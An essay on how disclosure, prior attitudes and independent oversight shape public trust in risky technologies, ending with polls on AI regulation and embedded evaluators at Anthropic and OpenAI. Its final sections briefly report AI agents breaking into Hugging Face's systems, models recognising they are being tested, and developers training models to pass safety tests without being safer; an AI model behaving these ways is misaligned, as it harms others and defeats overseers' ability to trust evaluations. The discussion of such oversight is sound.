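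Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, repeated the comparison with 10,519 people in twelve countries early in the COVID-19 pandemic. All participants read that about 17% of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10% to 34% slightly reduced trust in the figure but not in the people who had produced it. Saying only that the figure was uncertain reduced trust in both. Stedtnitz and colleagues suggest that a range reassures people because it implies that the sponsor has some control over the uncertainty.

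Not everyone reacts like this. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a research review, describes studies in which 25% to 49% of people took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8% to 20% took it as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence.

A sponsor can also overstate its doubts. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) changed its public information on vaccines and autism from stating that there was no link to stressing that a link could not be ruled out. In an experiment reported in the University of Copenhagen's *Uncertainty-based communication fuels vaccine scepticism* (2026), nearly 3,000 Americans read the old text, the new text or neither. Those who read the new text thought vaccines were riskier, were less willing to have them and trusted the health authority less.

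The new text misled readers about what scientists know, so this result is not good evidence against admitting uncertainty. The researchers recommended stating uncertainty in proportion to the evidence. An AI developer would make the same mistake, though in its own favour, if it responded to a well-documented failure by stressing how little anyone can know about such systems.

### When the bad news arrives later

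Most of these experiments measured trust immediately after people had read a message, so they do not show what happens to trust if the technology later turns out worse than expected. Stedtnitz and colleagues tested this with 2,165 British adults in December 2020. Participants first read an estimate of how safe or effective a hypothetical COVID-19 vaccine was, with or without a range around it. They then read updated results that were worse than the estimate but still just inside the range.

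The range did not reduce confidence in the vaccine at the first stage. At the second stage, people who had seen the range reacted less badly to the disappointing results than those who had seen only the estimate. The study measured beliefs about the vaccine and willingness to take it, so it provides only indirect evidence about trust in a sponsor.

Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022) measured trust in government in *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*. They showed 328 UK adults an announcement in which a government representative described vaccine effectiveness either with certainty or with its uncertainties, then gave them all conflicting information. Those who had read the confident announcement lost more trust in the government and more willingness to have the vaccine than the others, in both cases by about a third of a standard deviation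 (a measure of how widely people's answers vary).

This is good evidence that early candour can protect trust against later bad news, but the bad news came only a few screens after the warning in an online survey. Neither experiment followed people for months, during which they might have forgotten the warning or heard a politician deny that anyone had given it.

### The argument from silence

In the cases discussed so far, people knew what a sponsor had admitted or hidden. Often they know only that it has published nothing. Economists have argued that this silence should be enough for people to infer that the sponsor is withholding unfavorable information. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument in 1981. The standard example is a seller who knows the quality of a product better than the buyers do.

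Suppose five AI developers have had 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 safety incidents in the past year. The public knows these five numbers but not which developer has which. Any developer can publish its number at no cost, outsiders can verify it, and every developer wants the public to think its number is low. If all five stay silent, the public can only assume that each has had the average of 4 incidents. The developers with 0 and 2 incidents would then do better to publish. Once they do, the average among the silent developers rises to 6.

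| Step | Incidents at the silent developers | Number the public assumes | Who gains by publishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 | 4 | The developers with 0 and 2 |
| 2 | 4, 6, 8 | 6 | The developer with 4 |
| 3 | 6, 8 | 7 | The developer with 6 |
| 4 | 8 | 8 | Nobody |

Only the worst developer stays silent, and the public knows that it is the worst. This can happen immediately, because everyone can work through the reasoning in advance.

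In this argument, the developer with 6 incidents publishes because the public would otherwise assume it had 7, so the argument does not depend on people admiring honesty. The developer gains little by publishing, since people still learn that it has had more incidents than three of its competitors. White and Eiser's participants, by contrast, punished concealment as a fault in its own right. If both mechanisms work, people will suspect a silent sponsor before they find out what it is hiding and be angry with it afterwards.

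### Why sponsors can still get away with silence

In practice, many companies publish nothing and suffer little for it. One reason is that outsiders often cannot check what a company publishes. If nobody could check the five developers' numbers, all five would claim no incidents and the public would learn nothing. Checking individual reports is not enough, because a developer with eight incidents could publish honest reports of two, and outsiders might confirm every detail without discovering the other six. The argument requires outsiders to verify a complete count, which is much harder than verifying a single report.

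Disclosure can also harm a developer. It may have to pay lawyers and investigators, face lawsuits from victims, or reveal weaknesses that attackers can use. Suppose this harm is as bad for a developer as having the public believe it had 2.5 more incidents. The developers with 0 and 2 incidents still publish, leaving a silent group that averages 6 incidents. The developer with 4 incidents now does better to stay silent, because publishing would be as bad for it as having the public believe it had 6.5. The public can no longer distinguish it from the developers with 6 and 8, even if everyone reasons perfectly.

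The third difficulty is that readers may not be suspicious enough of silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested the argument in a laboratory game. A sender held private information and could reveal it or keep quiet, and a receiver had to decide what to make of the report or silence. Senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, but many receivers did not suspect silence enough unless they received repeated feedback. Senders predicted the receivers' behaviour accurately on average, and those who expected more credulous receivers presumably saw less reason to speak. In an earlier version of the research, under the same title, senders disclosed less often than the theory predicts.

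Suppose the public is credulous in this way and assumes that any silent developer among the five has had 4 incidents, whatever the others publish. The developers with 0 and 2 incidents still disclose. The developer with 4 gains nothing by disclosing, and those with 6 and 8 look better than they are if they stay silent. These three silent developers average 6 incidents, so the public underestimates their incidents by a third.

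An article on the economics site VoxEU concluded that policymakers should help customers understand "the sound of silence". A regulator might do this by publishing a list of companies that have not reported their incidents. Without such help, people seldom get the repeated feedback that could make them more suspicious of silence, because they learn what a silent company was hiding only when someone exposes it.

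### Whether concealment pays

White and Eiser measured only the trust lost when concealment fails, but a sponsor deciding whether to hide a miss will also consider the chance that the secret will hold. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a sponsor loses 1 point of trust if it admits a miss, 2.5 points if it hides the miss and someone exposes it, and nothing if the secret holds. A sponsor that cared only about its reputation would then conceal the miss whenever it thought the chance of exposure was below 40%.

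The argument that openness protects trust is therefore strongest when a fault has victims, many employees know about it, or an outside investigator has access to the records. It is weaker when only a few engineers have seen the fault, though the public would still want to know about it.

Another objection is that people may react differently to an imaginary vaccine than to a pause in a real vaccination campaign. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* offers some evidence from outside the laboratory. Of 763 people who were hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines, almost 35% reported that communication from scientists and politicians had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general. About 61% of this group felt that important information had been missing, and about 91% blamed messages they could not understand. The survey cannot show that fuller information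 would have kept their trust, because it covered only hesitant people, and people do not always know why they hold an opinion. But it suggests that publishing more information will achieve little if people cannot understand it.

A sponsor with nothing to admit is still trusted more than one that admits a serious fault. In White and Eiser's experiment, even the openly admitted miss reduced trust. This is reasonable, because trust should depend on how safely a sponsor behaves as well as on how honestly it reports. But a sponsor may also have nothing to admit because it has not looked for faults. Suppose one developer runs 1,000 safety tests and reports 10 failures, while another runs 20 tests and reports none. If the second developer's system fails 3% of the time, three times as often as the first one's, it still has a 54% chance of passing all 20 tests. Readers who saw only the number of failures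 would put more trust in the developer with the less safe system, so a sponsor that wants credit for candour has to publish how thoroughly it tested as well as what it found.

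## The view that people read disclosures through the trust they already have

On this view, the same disclosure can raise one reader's trust and lower another's, depending on how much each already trusted the organisation that published it. If a developer reports ten failures in 1,000 safety tests, a reader who trusts it may think it thorough, while one who does not may think it careless. Prior trust therefore matters more than candour. Readers forgive a good deal in an organisation they trust, but they give a distrusted one little credit for honesty because they suspect that the admission hides something worse.

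### Two readings of Three Mile Island

The best-known example is Slovic's account of the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where a reactor lost cooling water in March 1979 and part of its core melted. According to Slovic, people who trusted the nuclear industry thought the accident proved the design sound, because several layers of safety systems had shut the reactor down and contained most of the radiation. People who distrusted the industry concluded that the operators had not understood what was wrong or how to fix it, and that only luck had prevented a catastrophe. Both groups could accept the same facts, so a fuller accident report might not have led them to agree.

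Slovic did not measure these reactions, but Plous (1991) tested the idea in *Biases in the Assimilation of Technological Breakdowns* by giving supporters and opponents of a technology the same accounts of breakdowns that had not ended in disaster. Supporters focused on the safeguards that had worked, opponents focused on the fact that a breakdown had happened, and both tended to become more convinced of what they already believed.

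Eiser and White attribute such reactions to *cognitive consistency*, the desire for one's beliefs to agree with each other. Someone who hears bad news about a sponsor she trusts can dismiss the report as unreliable or treat the event as an exception. Either response takes less effort than rethinking her other beliefs about the sponsor.

Knowing more about the technology does not seem to remove the disagreement. Levi and Holder (1988), in *Psychological Factors in the Nuclear Power Controversy*, surveyed 289 students at a college near a nuclear plant. Supporters of nuclear power knew as many facts about it as opponents did, but they trusted information from government and industry officials more. *Local residents' attributions for nuclear decisions* (1989) found a similar division among 904 people in south-west England, where the industry was choosing a site for a new power station. The more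 residents favoured nuclear power, the less reliable they considered its critics.

How people read an accident depends on how it is described as well as on the trust they already have. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) studied near misses, events that could easily have ended in disaster but by chance did not. People who thought of a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the danger the next time and took more risks. Thinking of it as a disaster that almost happened counteracted this effect. A sponsor can encourage the more comfortable interpretation through its choice of words.

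### How one accident can drive two people apart

Two people can rationally react in opposite ways to the same news. Suppose two readers learn that staff at a nearby plant contained an accident. Reader A thinks there is an 80% chance that the plant has good managers, and Reader B thinks there is a 30% chance.

Readers A and B agree that good managers contain 90% of accidents and bad managers only 60%, but they disagree about why accidents happen. Reader A thinks equipment fails equally often everywhere, so every plant has a 10% chance of an accident each year. Reader B blames poor maintenance and thinks the chance is 2% under good managers and 9% under bad ones.

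| | Reader A | Reader B |
|---|---|---|
| Trust before the accident | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Chance of a contained accident under good managers | 10% × 0.9 = 9% | 2% × 0.9 = 1.8% |
| Chance of a contained accident under bad managers | 10% × 0.6 = 6% | 9% × 0.6 = 5.4% |
| What the accident suggests | Good management, by 1.5 to 1 | Bad management, by 3 to 1 |
| Trust after the accident | 0.86 | 0.125 |

Both readers have applied Bayes' rule correctly, yet the gap between them has grown from 0.50 to about 0.73.

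The two readers moved in opposite directions because they held different beliefs about accidents, not because they started with different levels of trust. If Reader A had shared Reader B's beliefs about accidents, her trust would have fallen from 0.80 to 0.57. The same news widens the gap in trust only if people who trust a sponsor also tend to think that accidents reveal little about its managers. This is plausible, because anyone who blamed managers for accidents would probably have lost trust in them after earlier accidents.

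A sponsor might narrow the gap by publishing figures on how often accidents happen at well-run and badly run plants. But Reader B would have to believe the figures, and would probably want them from someone other than the sponsor.

### Studies of prior attitudes

Cvetkovich, Siegrist and colleagues (2002), in *New Information and Social Trust*, used two surveys covering the nuclear and food supply industries to examine prior trust. People who already distrusted an industry trusted it less than other people did after hearing either good or bad news. This alone does not show that they read the news differently, since people who start with less trust will end with less even if the news affects everyone equally.

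Survey respondents' ratings of the news itself are better evidence. In the nuclear survey, distrustful people rated both good and bad news less positively than trusting people did. They also found bad news more informative than good news, and more informative than trusting people found it.

Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004) asked 396 people in Britain how various events would affect their trust in the regulation of genetically modified (GM) food. Bad news had a larger average effect than good news, as in Slovic's study. But most British people who had an opinion opposed GM food, so the average might have reflected their opposition rather than a general tendency to give bad news more weight.

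When Poortinga and Pidgeon separated people by attitude, those with clearly positive or negative views interpreted the events to fit them. People in the middle still reacted more strongly to bad news than to good news. Prior attitudes therefore explained much, but not all, of the asymmetry.

White and Eiser tested the same explanation by varying the industry. They wrote six good and six bad events and told participants that these had happened in either the nuclear industry or the pharmaceutical industry, which participants viewed less negatively. In the working paper, Eiser and White reported that bad news affected trust more than good news did in the nuclear industry, and that the reverse was true in the pharmaceutical industry. They attributed this difference to prior attitudes.

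White and Eiser were more cautious in the journal article, where they wrote that the asymmetry was "even less evident" for pharmaceuticals and reported a reversal only for policies. They also preferred a different explanation, that people respond to how much a piece of news reveals about a sponsor. It is hard to decide between the two explanations from this comparison, because people both like nuclear power less and consider it more dangerous. A fault at a nuclear plant may therefore matter more even to someone with no prejudice against the industry.

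An experiment on food colouring avoids this problem because everyone judged the same product. White and three colleagues found that bad news affected trust more than good news only among people who already had a negative attitude to colourings. In a second study, on vitamins, good news tended to have the larger effect.

These studies show that prior attitudes influence how people react to safety news, but they cannot establish that prior attitudes matter more than candour because, like Slovic's study, they did not vary whether the sponsor had admitted the bad news or hidden it. Kerr and colleagues' experiments are evidence against this account, since balanced messages raised trust mainly among people with neutral or negative views, who should be the hardest to win over if it were correct.

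### Attitudes before and after Chernobyl

Eiser, Spears and Webley's survey of the same people before and after the Chernobyl accident tests this view with real news. Respondents became more opposed to an existing nuclear plant about 16 kilometres away and to new plants. According to Eiser and White, however, the shift was modest, and people's earlier attitudes still predicted their later ones well.

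This is weaker support than it seems. Suppose five residents rate their support for nuclear power at 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, and the accident lowers each rating by two points. Their old ratings still predict their new ones perfectly, even though everyone reacted identically. British residents also had reason to think that an accident in a Soviet reactor of a different design revealed little about their local plant.

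*Beliefs, Attitudes, and Intentions toward Nuclear Energy before and after Chernobyl* reports on a Dutch sample surveyed two months before the accident and one, six and nineteen months after it. Attitudes were less favourable after one month and had partly recovered after six. But after nineteen months they were more hostile than in any earlier survey, so a study that ended at six months would have missed the lasting change.

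The Dutch researchers also found only a weak relation between how much people said their attitudes had changed and how much their attitudes had actually changed. This casts some doubt on every experiment that asks people to estimate how a piece of news would change their trust, including Slovic's.

Average attitudes can also appear stable while individuals change their minds. *The stability of nuclear attitudes after Chernobyl* followed 286 people through five surveys between December 1986 and October 1988. Individual attitudes were considerably less stable than the average because changes in opposite directions partly cancelled out. Supporters of nuclear power were less stable in their attitudes than opponents and had more mixed feelings about its risks and benefits. If prior attitudes make people less likely to change their minds after unwelcome news, the effect seems stronger among opponents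 than supporters.

Less dramatic news than Chernobyl could also change attitudes. *Nuclear waste* (1987) describes a survey of 805 people in south-west England before and after a television documentary about safety at Sellafield, a nuclear reprocessing plant in the north-west. Their attitudes became significantly more anti-nuclear.

The measured effect of an accident also depends on what a survey asks. McDaniels (1988) surveyed one population shortly before Chernobyl and again about a month afterward, and found that dread of nuclear power had risen while its perceived severity had fallen. *Effects of the Chernobyl accident on public perceptions* likewise concluded that experience of a major accident can make people feel less threatened. None of these surveys measured trust in the companies that ran the plants.

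### Shared values and past performance

Risk researchers Timothy Earle and Michael Siegrist proposed a reason why some trust survives bad news. They distinguish *trust*, which in their narrower sense comes from believing that a sponsor shares one's values, from *confidence*, which comes from the sponsor's past performance. Polls about confidence in an institution do not usually make this distinction.

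A resident who believes that a plant's managers care about the town as much as she does may blame an accident on bad luck. Her neighbour, who trusted the plant because of its clean record, loses that reason after the accident. Of the three judgements behind trust, confidence is mostly about ability, while trust in Earle and Siegrist's sense is closer to care and honesty.

*The Mechanism of Trust in Risk perception* (2013), a review of this debate, argues that Slovic found trust fragile because he measured confidence rather than trust, and did so in an industry the public considered very dangerous. This is only partly convincing, because the lies and cover-ups that badly damaged trust in his study reflect the managers' values more than their technical performance. Trust based on shared values may survive an accident but not evidence that the organization never shared those values.

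In Earle and Siegrist's model, people may also judge poor performance less harshly when they trust a sponsor's motives. Twyman, Harvey and Harries (2008), in *Trust in motives, trust in competence*, tested this with 152 students, who estimated the yearly risk of death from activities such as scuba diving and mining. Each student received estimates from two advisers, one from a government agency and one from a consumer organisation. One adviser was much more accurate than the other. The students also read the advisers' opinions on five statements about values, such as whether money matters more than most things. One adviser agreed with the student on all five, and the other on none.

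After sixteen rounds in which they learned the correct answers, the students made sixteen more estimates without feedback. They relied more on the adviser who had been more accurate and on the adviser who shared their values. But the two effects were independent, so students did not excuse inaccurate advice from an adviser who shared their values. This counts against the idea that trust changes how people read bad news. However, the students had known the advisers only during the experiment, and loyalty to a sponsor might have a stronger effect after many years.

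Trust and confidence are also difficult to separate outside the laboratory, as Siegrist (2010) discussed in *Trust and Confidence*. A long safety record may persuade people that managers share their concern for safety, and a serious accident would then damage both trust and confidence. The distinction still makes candour more important than a simple emphasis on prior trust suggests, because a cover-up could damage the kind of trust that might have survived the fault itself.

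### Dario Amodei on distrust of AI

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has made a similar argument about AI. In a post on X on 15 August 2026, quoted by Willison (2026), he agreed that the public had a negative view of AI but denied that warnings from him or other AI leaders were the main cause. "I think it is fundamentally a crisis of trust," he wrote. He argued that ordinary people had distrusted companies, governments and the technology industry for decades, and that AI was only the latest example. *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026) reports that he also claimed honesty about AI's risks was no worse for public trust than ignoring them, and might be better.

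Amodei was answering critics who blamed him for the public's gloom, so he had an interest in an explanation that began decades before Anthropic existed. Others without that interest have made a similar point. Common Dreams (2026) quotes Russell Brandom, an editor at the technology site TechCrunch, who attributed distrust of the AI industry largely to people's experience of social media. If he is right, people judge AI developers partly by what other technology companies did to them.

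Old distrust can explain why trust in AI companies is low, but it cannot easily explain recent changes. Fortune (2026) describes a Gallup survey in which nearly half of American adults under 30 said AI did more harm than good, a sharp rise from the year before. Trust in businesses' use of AI had fallen after two years of gains. Something must have changed during those years, perhaps the news about AI, people's experience of using it or their fears for their jobs.

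As a remedy, Amodei proposed delivering real benefits, such as curing cancer, instead of advertising. In Earle and Siegrist's terms, a cure would mainly increase confidence, because it would show that the company's technology worked. Someone who suspects AI companies of wanting to exploit people could accept that the cure worked and still expect the company to overcharge for it.

### Why attitudes sometimes change a great deal

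The Los Angeles Times (1994) reports that 58% of Americans were willing to have a nuclear plant in their community in 1971, but only 28% were in 1980. Opinion had begun to turn before the accident at Three Mile Island. These polls measured acceptance rather than trust, but anyone who thinks people fit every piece of news to their existing attitudes still has to explain why opinion moved so much.

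One explanation is that moderate reactions to each disclosure can add up to a complete change of mind. Suppose Reader A hears about four separate faults and, despite her trust in the plant, considers each of them twice as likely under bad managers as under good ones. Her trust falls from 0.80 to 0.67, 0.50, 0.33 and then 0.20, which is lower than Reader B's initial trust.

Trust can also collapse when people change their explanation of past events. Imagine that Reader A has heard about five contained accidents and still believes that accidents are equally common everywhere. If we ignore the years without accidents, each accident has raised her trust, which is now 0.97. An investigation then convinces her that poor maintenance causes most accidents, as Reader B always thought. She has to reconsider all five accidents, and her trust falls to about 0.02. Her trust had looked stable but could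 fall this far because it depended on a single belief, which an outsider with access to the maintenance records could disprove.

Large shifts in trust can occur without people with firm opinions changing their minds. Poortinga and Pidgeon found that bad news can move people in the middle. Supporters with mixed feelings are also less steady than committed opponents. Many other people have no existing attitude to shape how they interpret the news. Most American adults in Laughlin's data had no opinion of Anthropic, so a widely reported incident could create their baseline trust in the company instead of being interpreted through it.

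Public acceptance of a technology can change for reasons unrelated to safety information. Wiegman and Gutteling (1995) report that about 60% of the Dutch population had a negative attitude to large-scale nuclear power from 1986 to 1993, and that attitudes recovered only slightly after Chernobyl. Nearly forty years after the accident, NL Times' *Majority of Dutch favor more nuclear energy* reported that 56% of respondents wanted nuclear power to play a larger role, and linked the change to rising energy prices during a war in Iran. Chernobyl still shaped respondents' concerns, so they may have decided that they needed the plants without trusting the operators any more than before.

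## The view that outside control earns trust, and whether the public trusts government to supply it

People who distrust a sponsor tend to distrust the figures it publishes, so it cannot easily regain their trust by arguing its case. Supporters of outside control conclude that somebody else has to supply the evidence. They think safety information helps the public only if an independent body can check it and act on what it finds. Slovic's results give this view some support, since the only good news that built much trust in his imaginary nuclear plant was that a local board had the power to shut it down.

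Outside control also leaves the public with less to judge than openness does. People who read a candid system card have to judge it themselves, but if they know that an inspector has examined the developer's records and could have stopped the release, they only have to decide whether to trust the inspector. In the United States, however, the obvious employer for such an inspector is the government, which most people do not trust.

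### Onora O'Neill on well-placed trust

The philosopher Onora O'Neill made the best-known argument of this kind in a series of BBC lectures. *Without Trust We Cannot Stand* (O'Neill, 2002) responds to the claim that Britain had a crisis of trust, which politicians and campaigners hoped to solve with more transparency and stricter accountability. She thought they had misunderstood the problem. Her later *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?* says that "More trust is not an intelligent aim in this life." The people who gave their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff, for example, had too much trust. People should instead aim to trust those who are trustworthy and no one else.

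To decide whether to trust a developer, people need information and some way to judge it, and publication provides only the information. Someone faced with hundreds of pages may not know who compiled them, whether they are accurate or what they leave out. O'Neill thought that people in this position often fall back on cynicism and half-belief, which is reasonable because they cannot check anything. Publication may even make the information worse, because people may write less honestly when they know that everything they write will become public. Her examples include employers who write uninformative references. An AI developer that expects lawyers to read its incident reports has a similar reason to be vague.

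O'Neill argued that deception, more than secrecy, destroys trust. Patients trust doctors who keep medical records confidential, and close relatives trust each other without disclosing everything. Publishing more documents does not necessarily reduce deception. This view partly agrees with the argument for openness, since White and Eiser's participants also punished managers who hid an accident. But O'Neill would not expect a company to gain much trust by publishing documents that no outsider could verify.

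She proposed "intelligent accountability", in which institutions explain their successes and failures to independent people who have enough time and experience to assess the evidence and report on it. She contrasted this with targets and league tables, on which institutions learn to score well without doing better work. A school that wants better exam results, for example, has a reason to choose an easier exam. An AI developer judged by its score on a published safety test could likewise train its model to pass the test without making the model safer in other situations.

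In 2009, O'Neill applied the argument to auditing in *What makes a Good Auditor?*. An audit should affect trust only if it reveals whether the audited body is trustworthy. Its two purposes are to give institutions a reason to behave well and to help outsiders decide whether to trust them, and it can achieve one without the other. For example, a technical review might lead a developer to fix a dangerous fault but not help the public decide whether to trust the developer, because only specialists can understand the review.

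O'Neill also observed that Britain had spent twenty or thirty years strengthening accountability while polls showed trust declining, and suggested that Britain had chosen the wrong remedy. This is weak evidence, because falling trust may have caused the demand for stricter accountability, and trust might have fallen further without it. In the earlier lectures, she had also doubted that polls showed people had actually come to trust institutions less. She pointed out that people who tell pollsters they distrust companies still drink tap water and take medicines, although they could often avoid both. If she is right, the polls are also poor evidence that accountability has failed to restore trust.

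O'Neill's point about tap water suggests that the growing use of chatbots shows more trust in AI than people admit to, though asking a chatbot for a recipe requires little trust in its developer. Nobody can opt out of the danger that a model will break into a hospital's computers, and O'Neill accepted that actions reveal little about trust when people have no choice.

### What an independent check adds

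An example with invented numbers shows why the independence of a safety check matters. Suppose a resident thinks there is a 40% chance that an AI developer is careful. A careful developer's model passes any safety check 95% of the time. The checks differ only in how often they pass a careless developer's model.

| Who declares the model safe | Chance that a careful developer passes | Chance that a careless developer passes | Trust after a pass |
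|---|---|---|---|
| The developer, with no outside check | 95% | 95% | 0.40 |
| A lenient auditor | 95% | 80% | 0.44 |
| A strict auditor | 95% | 20% | 0.76 |

The developer's own assurance does not change her trust, because a careless developer would give the same assurance. A pass from the strict auditor nearly doubles her trust. If she cannot tell which kind of auditor it was, and thinks each equally likely, a pass raises her trust only to 0.56. A strict auditor's pass therefore has less than half as much effect on trust when the public cannot tell that the auditor is strict.

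As in the example of accidents and clean years, average trust stays at 0.40, because trust in the developers that fail the strict audit drops to 0.04. The audit has moved trust from careless developers towards careful ones, which is what O'Neill wants, but it would disappoint companies that hoped audits would make the industry more popular.

The power to stop a release can achieve more because it changes how developers behave. Suppose half of the careless developers become careful once they know that a failed audit will keep their models off the market. The share of careful developers rises from 40% to 70%, and a resident who understands this can reasonably trust developers more before seeing any audit. The power also protects her from developers that remain careless. If they had to obey the strict auditor, only 20% of their models would reach the public, compared with 60% if they could release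 half of the models that failed.

### Whom Americans want to judge AI's safety

Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports an October 2026 poll that asked Americans to choose the three bodies they most trusted to regulate AI. Independent experts outside government and the AI industry came first, with 48%. A new federal agency similar to the Food and Drug Administration got 33%, and AI companies and an international organization got 21% each. Another 17% trusted none of the options.

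Independent experts have a clear lead, but more than half of the respondents left them out of their three choices. "Independent experts" is also an attractive description that names nobody. A real panel would have a source of funding, and its members would have political opinions and former employers, so it might be less popular than the description.

Public Citizen's *Big Tech Keeps Selling AI. The Public Still Isn't Buying It* cites an older survey, from 2025, by the polling company Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy organisation. In that survey, 72% of US adults wanted independent experts to test the safety of AI products, and 80% wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result. Support for maintaining these rules was 88% among Democrats and 79% among both Republicans and independents.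 Public Citizen campaigns for AI regulation and chose which polls to include in its summary, but these results agree with Navigator's.

Support is even higher in Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a June survey of 1,690 US adults. In it, 89% supported independent review of the most powerful systems before release, and 80% wanted the federal government to be able to block a system found to pose a risk. However, 89% also supported making companies publish their safety test results. Respondents were not asked to choose between outside control and disclosure, so the survey cannot show whether they think outside control would earn more trust.

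The figure of 89% may also exaggerate how settled people's opinions are. The published answers to the questions on review and disclosure add up to 100% and include no "unsure" responses. Verasight did offer such an option when it asked whether people trusted the US government or the developer Anthropic more to determine whether a model was safe. In response, 56% said they did not know enough about the situation, 30% chose the government and 14% chose Anthropic.

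People may favour the government over a company without trusting the government much, because they think a company should not judge its own product. In the same survey, 49% wanted the government to have the final say in safety disputes, while 16% wanted the companies to have it. Only 9% believed that the industry's proposed regulations were mainly meant to protect the public.

### Doubts about the regulator

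Independent experts can test a model without government help if the developer gives them access. They need legal authority to demand access or block a release. Anyone who wants experts to have that authority therefore has to rely on politicians to appoint them, fund them and let them work without interference.

Most Americans doubt that the government will regulate AI well. Fox News (2026) polled 1,005 registered voters in January and found that 63% lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, while 36% had some or a great deal. CBS News (2026) asked 2,064 adults in May whether government policy would ensure that AI was used appropriately, and two-thirds thought it certainly or probably would not. In an October poll by Reuters and Ipsos, 57% of voters said the administration did not take the risks of AI seriously enough, and 54% said the same of Congress.

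These doubts are compatible with the demand for regulation. In Navigator Research's poll, 66% of Americans wanted more regulation of AI and only 12% wanted less. Someone who thinks the government is doing too little has reason both to want more regulation and to doubt that it will arrive. The polls also measure different doubts. Fox asked about the government's ability, while the Reuters/Ipsos question was closer to whether politicians care. Hiring more engineers might improve the government's ability but would not make politicians care more.

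Confidence also depends on party. In Fox News polling, the main groups of voters with majority confidence were supporters of President Trump's MAGA movement (57%), Republican men (55%) and people who called themselves very conservative (52%). CBS News found Republicans divided, while most Democrats and independents were doubtful. Yet the Fox polls show little change in overall confidence since 2023, when a Democrat was president, possibly because Republicans gained confidence while Democrats lost it. If so, the polls partly measure whether people like the current president, and a federal AI regulator might lose half its supporters at every change of government.

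Demand for regulation is less partisan. Navigator Research found that 74% of Democrats, 61% of Republicans and 56% of independents wanted more regulation. But neither party has benefited much from this agreement. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September poll of 2,140 adults. In it, 23% trusted the Democrats to handle AI better and 21% the Republicans, while 39% said neither party could be trusted to do a good job. Only 31% approved of how Trump was handling AI.

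Some people who distrust the federal government may trust their own state more. Public Citizen cites a May 2025 survey of likely voters in which 53% trusted state and local leaders more than politicians in Congress to regulate AI appropriately. Respondents also preferred state regulation to federal regulation by more than three to one.

### Trust in government outside the United States

The public does not always doubt government. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) includes an Ipsos survey of 23,216 adults in 30 countries, carried out in March and April 2025. Across the 30 countries, 54% trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly.

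| Country | Trust their government to regulate AI responsibly |
|---|---|
| Singapore | 81% |
| Indonesia | 76% |
| Germany | 49% |
| France | 42% |
| Canada | 40% |
| Great Britain | 39% |
| Japan | 32% |
| United States | 31% |

The United States came last, although the exact figure depends on how the question is worded. When Pew asked Americans in the same year whether they trusted their government to regulate AI effectively, 44% said they did and 47% said they did not. About as many Americans, 43%, trusted the European Union to do it.

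None of this shows which governments regulate AI well. People in Singapore may trust their government because it is competent, because they have heard little criticism of it, or because they trust it in general. A government-backed evaluation report could reassure many people in Singapore but few in the United States, even if the evaluators did the same work.

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests advanced models and publishes some of its findings. Ipsos found that 39% of Britons trusted their government to regulate AI, compared with 31% of Americans. The institute's work may not explain this gap, because the two countries differ in many other ways and Ipsos asked about the government rather than the institute. Only a panel survey or an experiment could show whether the institute's reports change trust.

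Researchers would need to ask separately about trust in the institute, the government and the developer. A report that exposed a dangerous fault might raise trust in the institute for finding it and lower trust in the developer. It might also lower trust in the government, if people learned that the institute could not stop the model's release.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

The most ambitious outside checks in 2026 have come from agreements between AI developers and evaluators, not from governments. Supporters of these agreements argue that testing a finished model from outside is no longer enough. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives several reasons. A model can do harm inside the company long before its release. Its safety also depends on the company's procedures, which outsiders cannot see by testing the model.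 They cannot tell, for example, whether monitoring covers every use of it. And a model may recognize that it is being tested.

Apollo Research evaluates AI models, so it stands to gain from deeper access, but it has a strong example to support its case. In July 2026, agents built on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo argues that tests of the final version could not have caught the problem because it arose much earlier in development.

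In September, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, had begun work on these terms. Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or reveal commercial secrets, so evaluators would see the evidence and publish their conclusions instead. This arrangement resembles O'Neill's proposal to have knowledgeable people examine evidence that the public cannot assess.

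According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can question publicly without revealing the redacted content. Other evaluators have more limited arrangements. For example, SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of one Anthropic risk report and needs permission to publish.

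OpenAI's evaluators have narrower terms. The company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four of them on 16 November: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, set out what each could do. METR will look for misaligned behaviour (behaviour the developers did not intend) in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, training in which a model learns from rewards. METR can set its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledged that the work was narrower than METR had proposed. The table compares the other terms with those at Anthropic.

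| Evaluator and developer | What it can examine | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Most internal systems, but not customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Its findings, subject to narrow redactions that it can challenge publicly |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in one risk report | What Anthropic approves |
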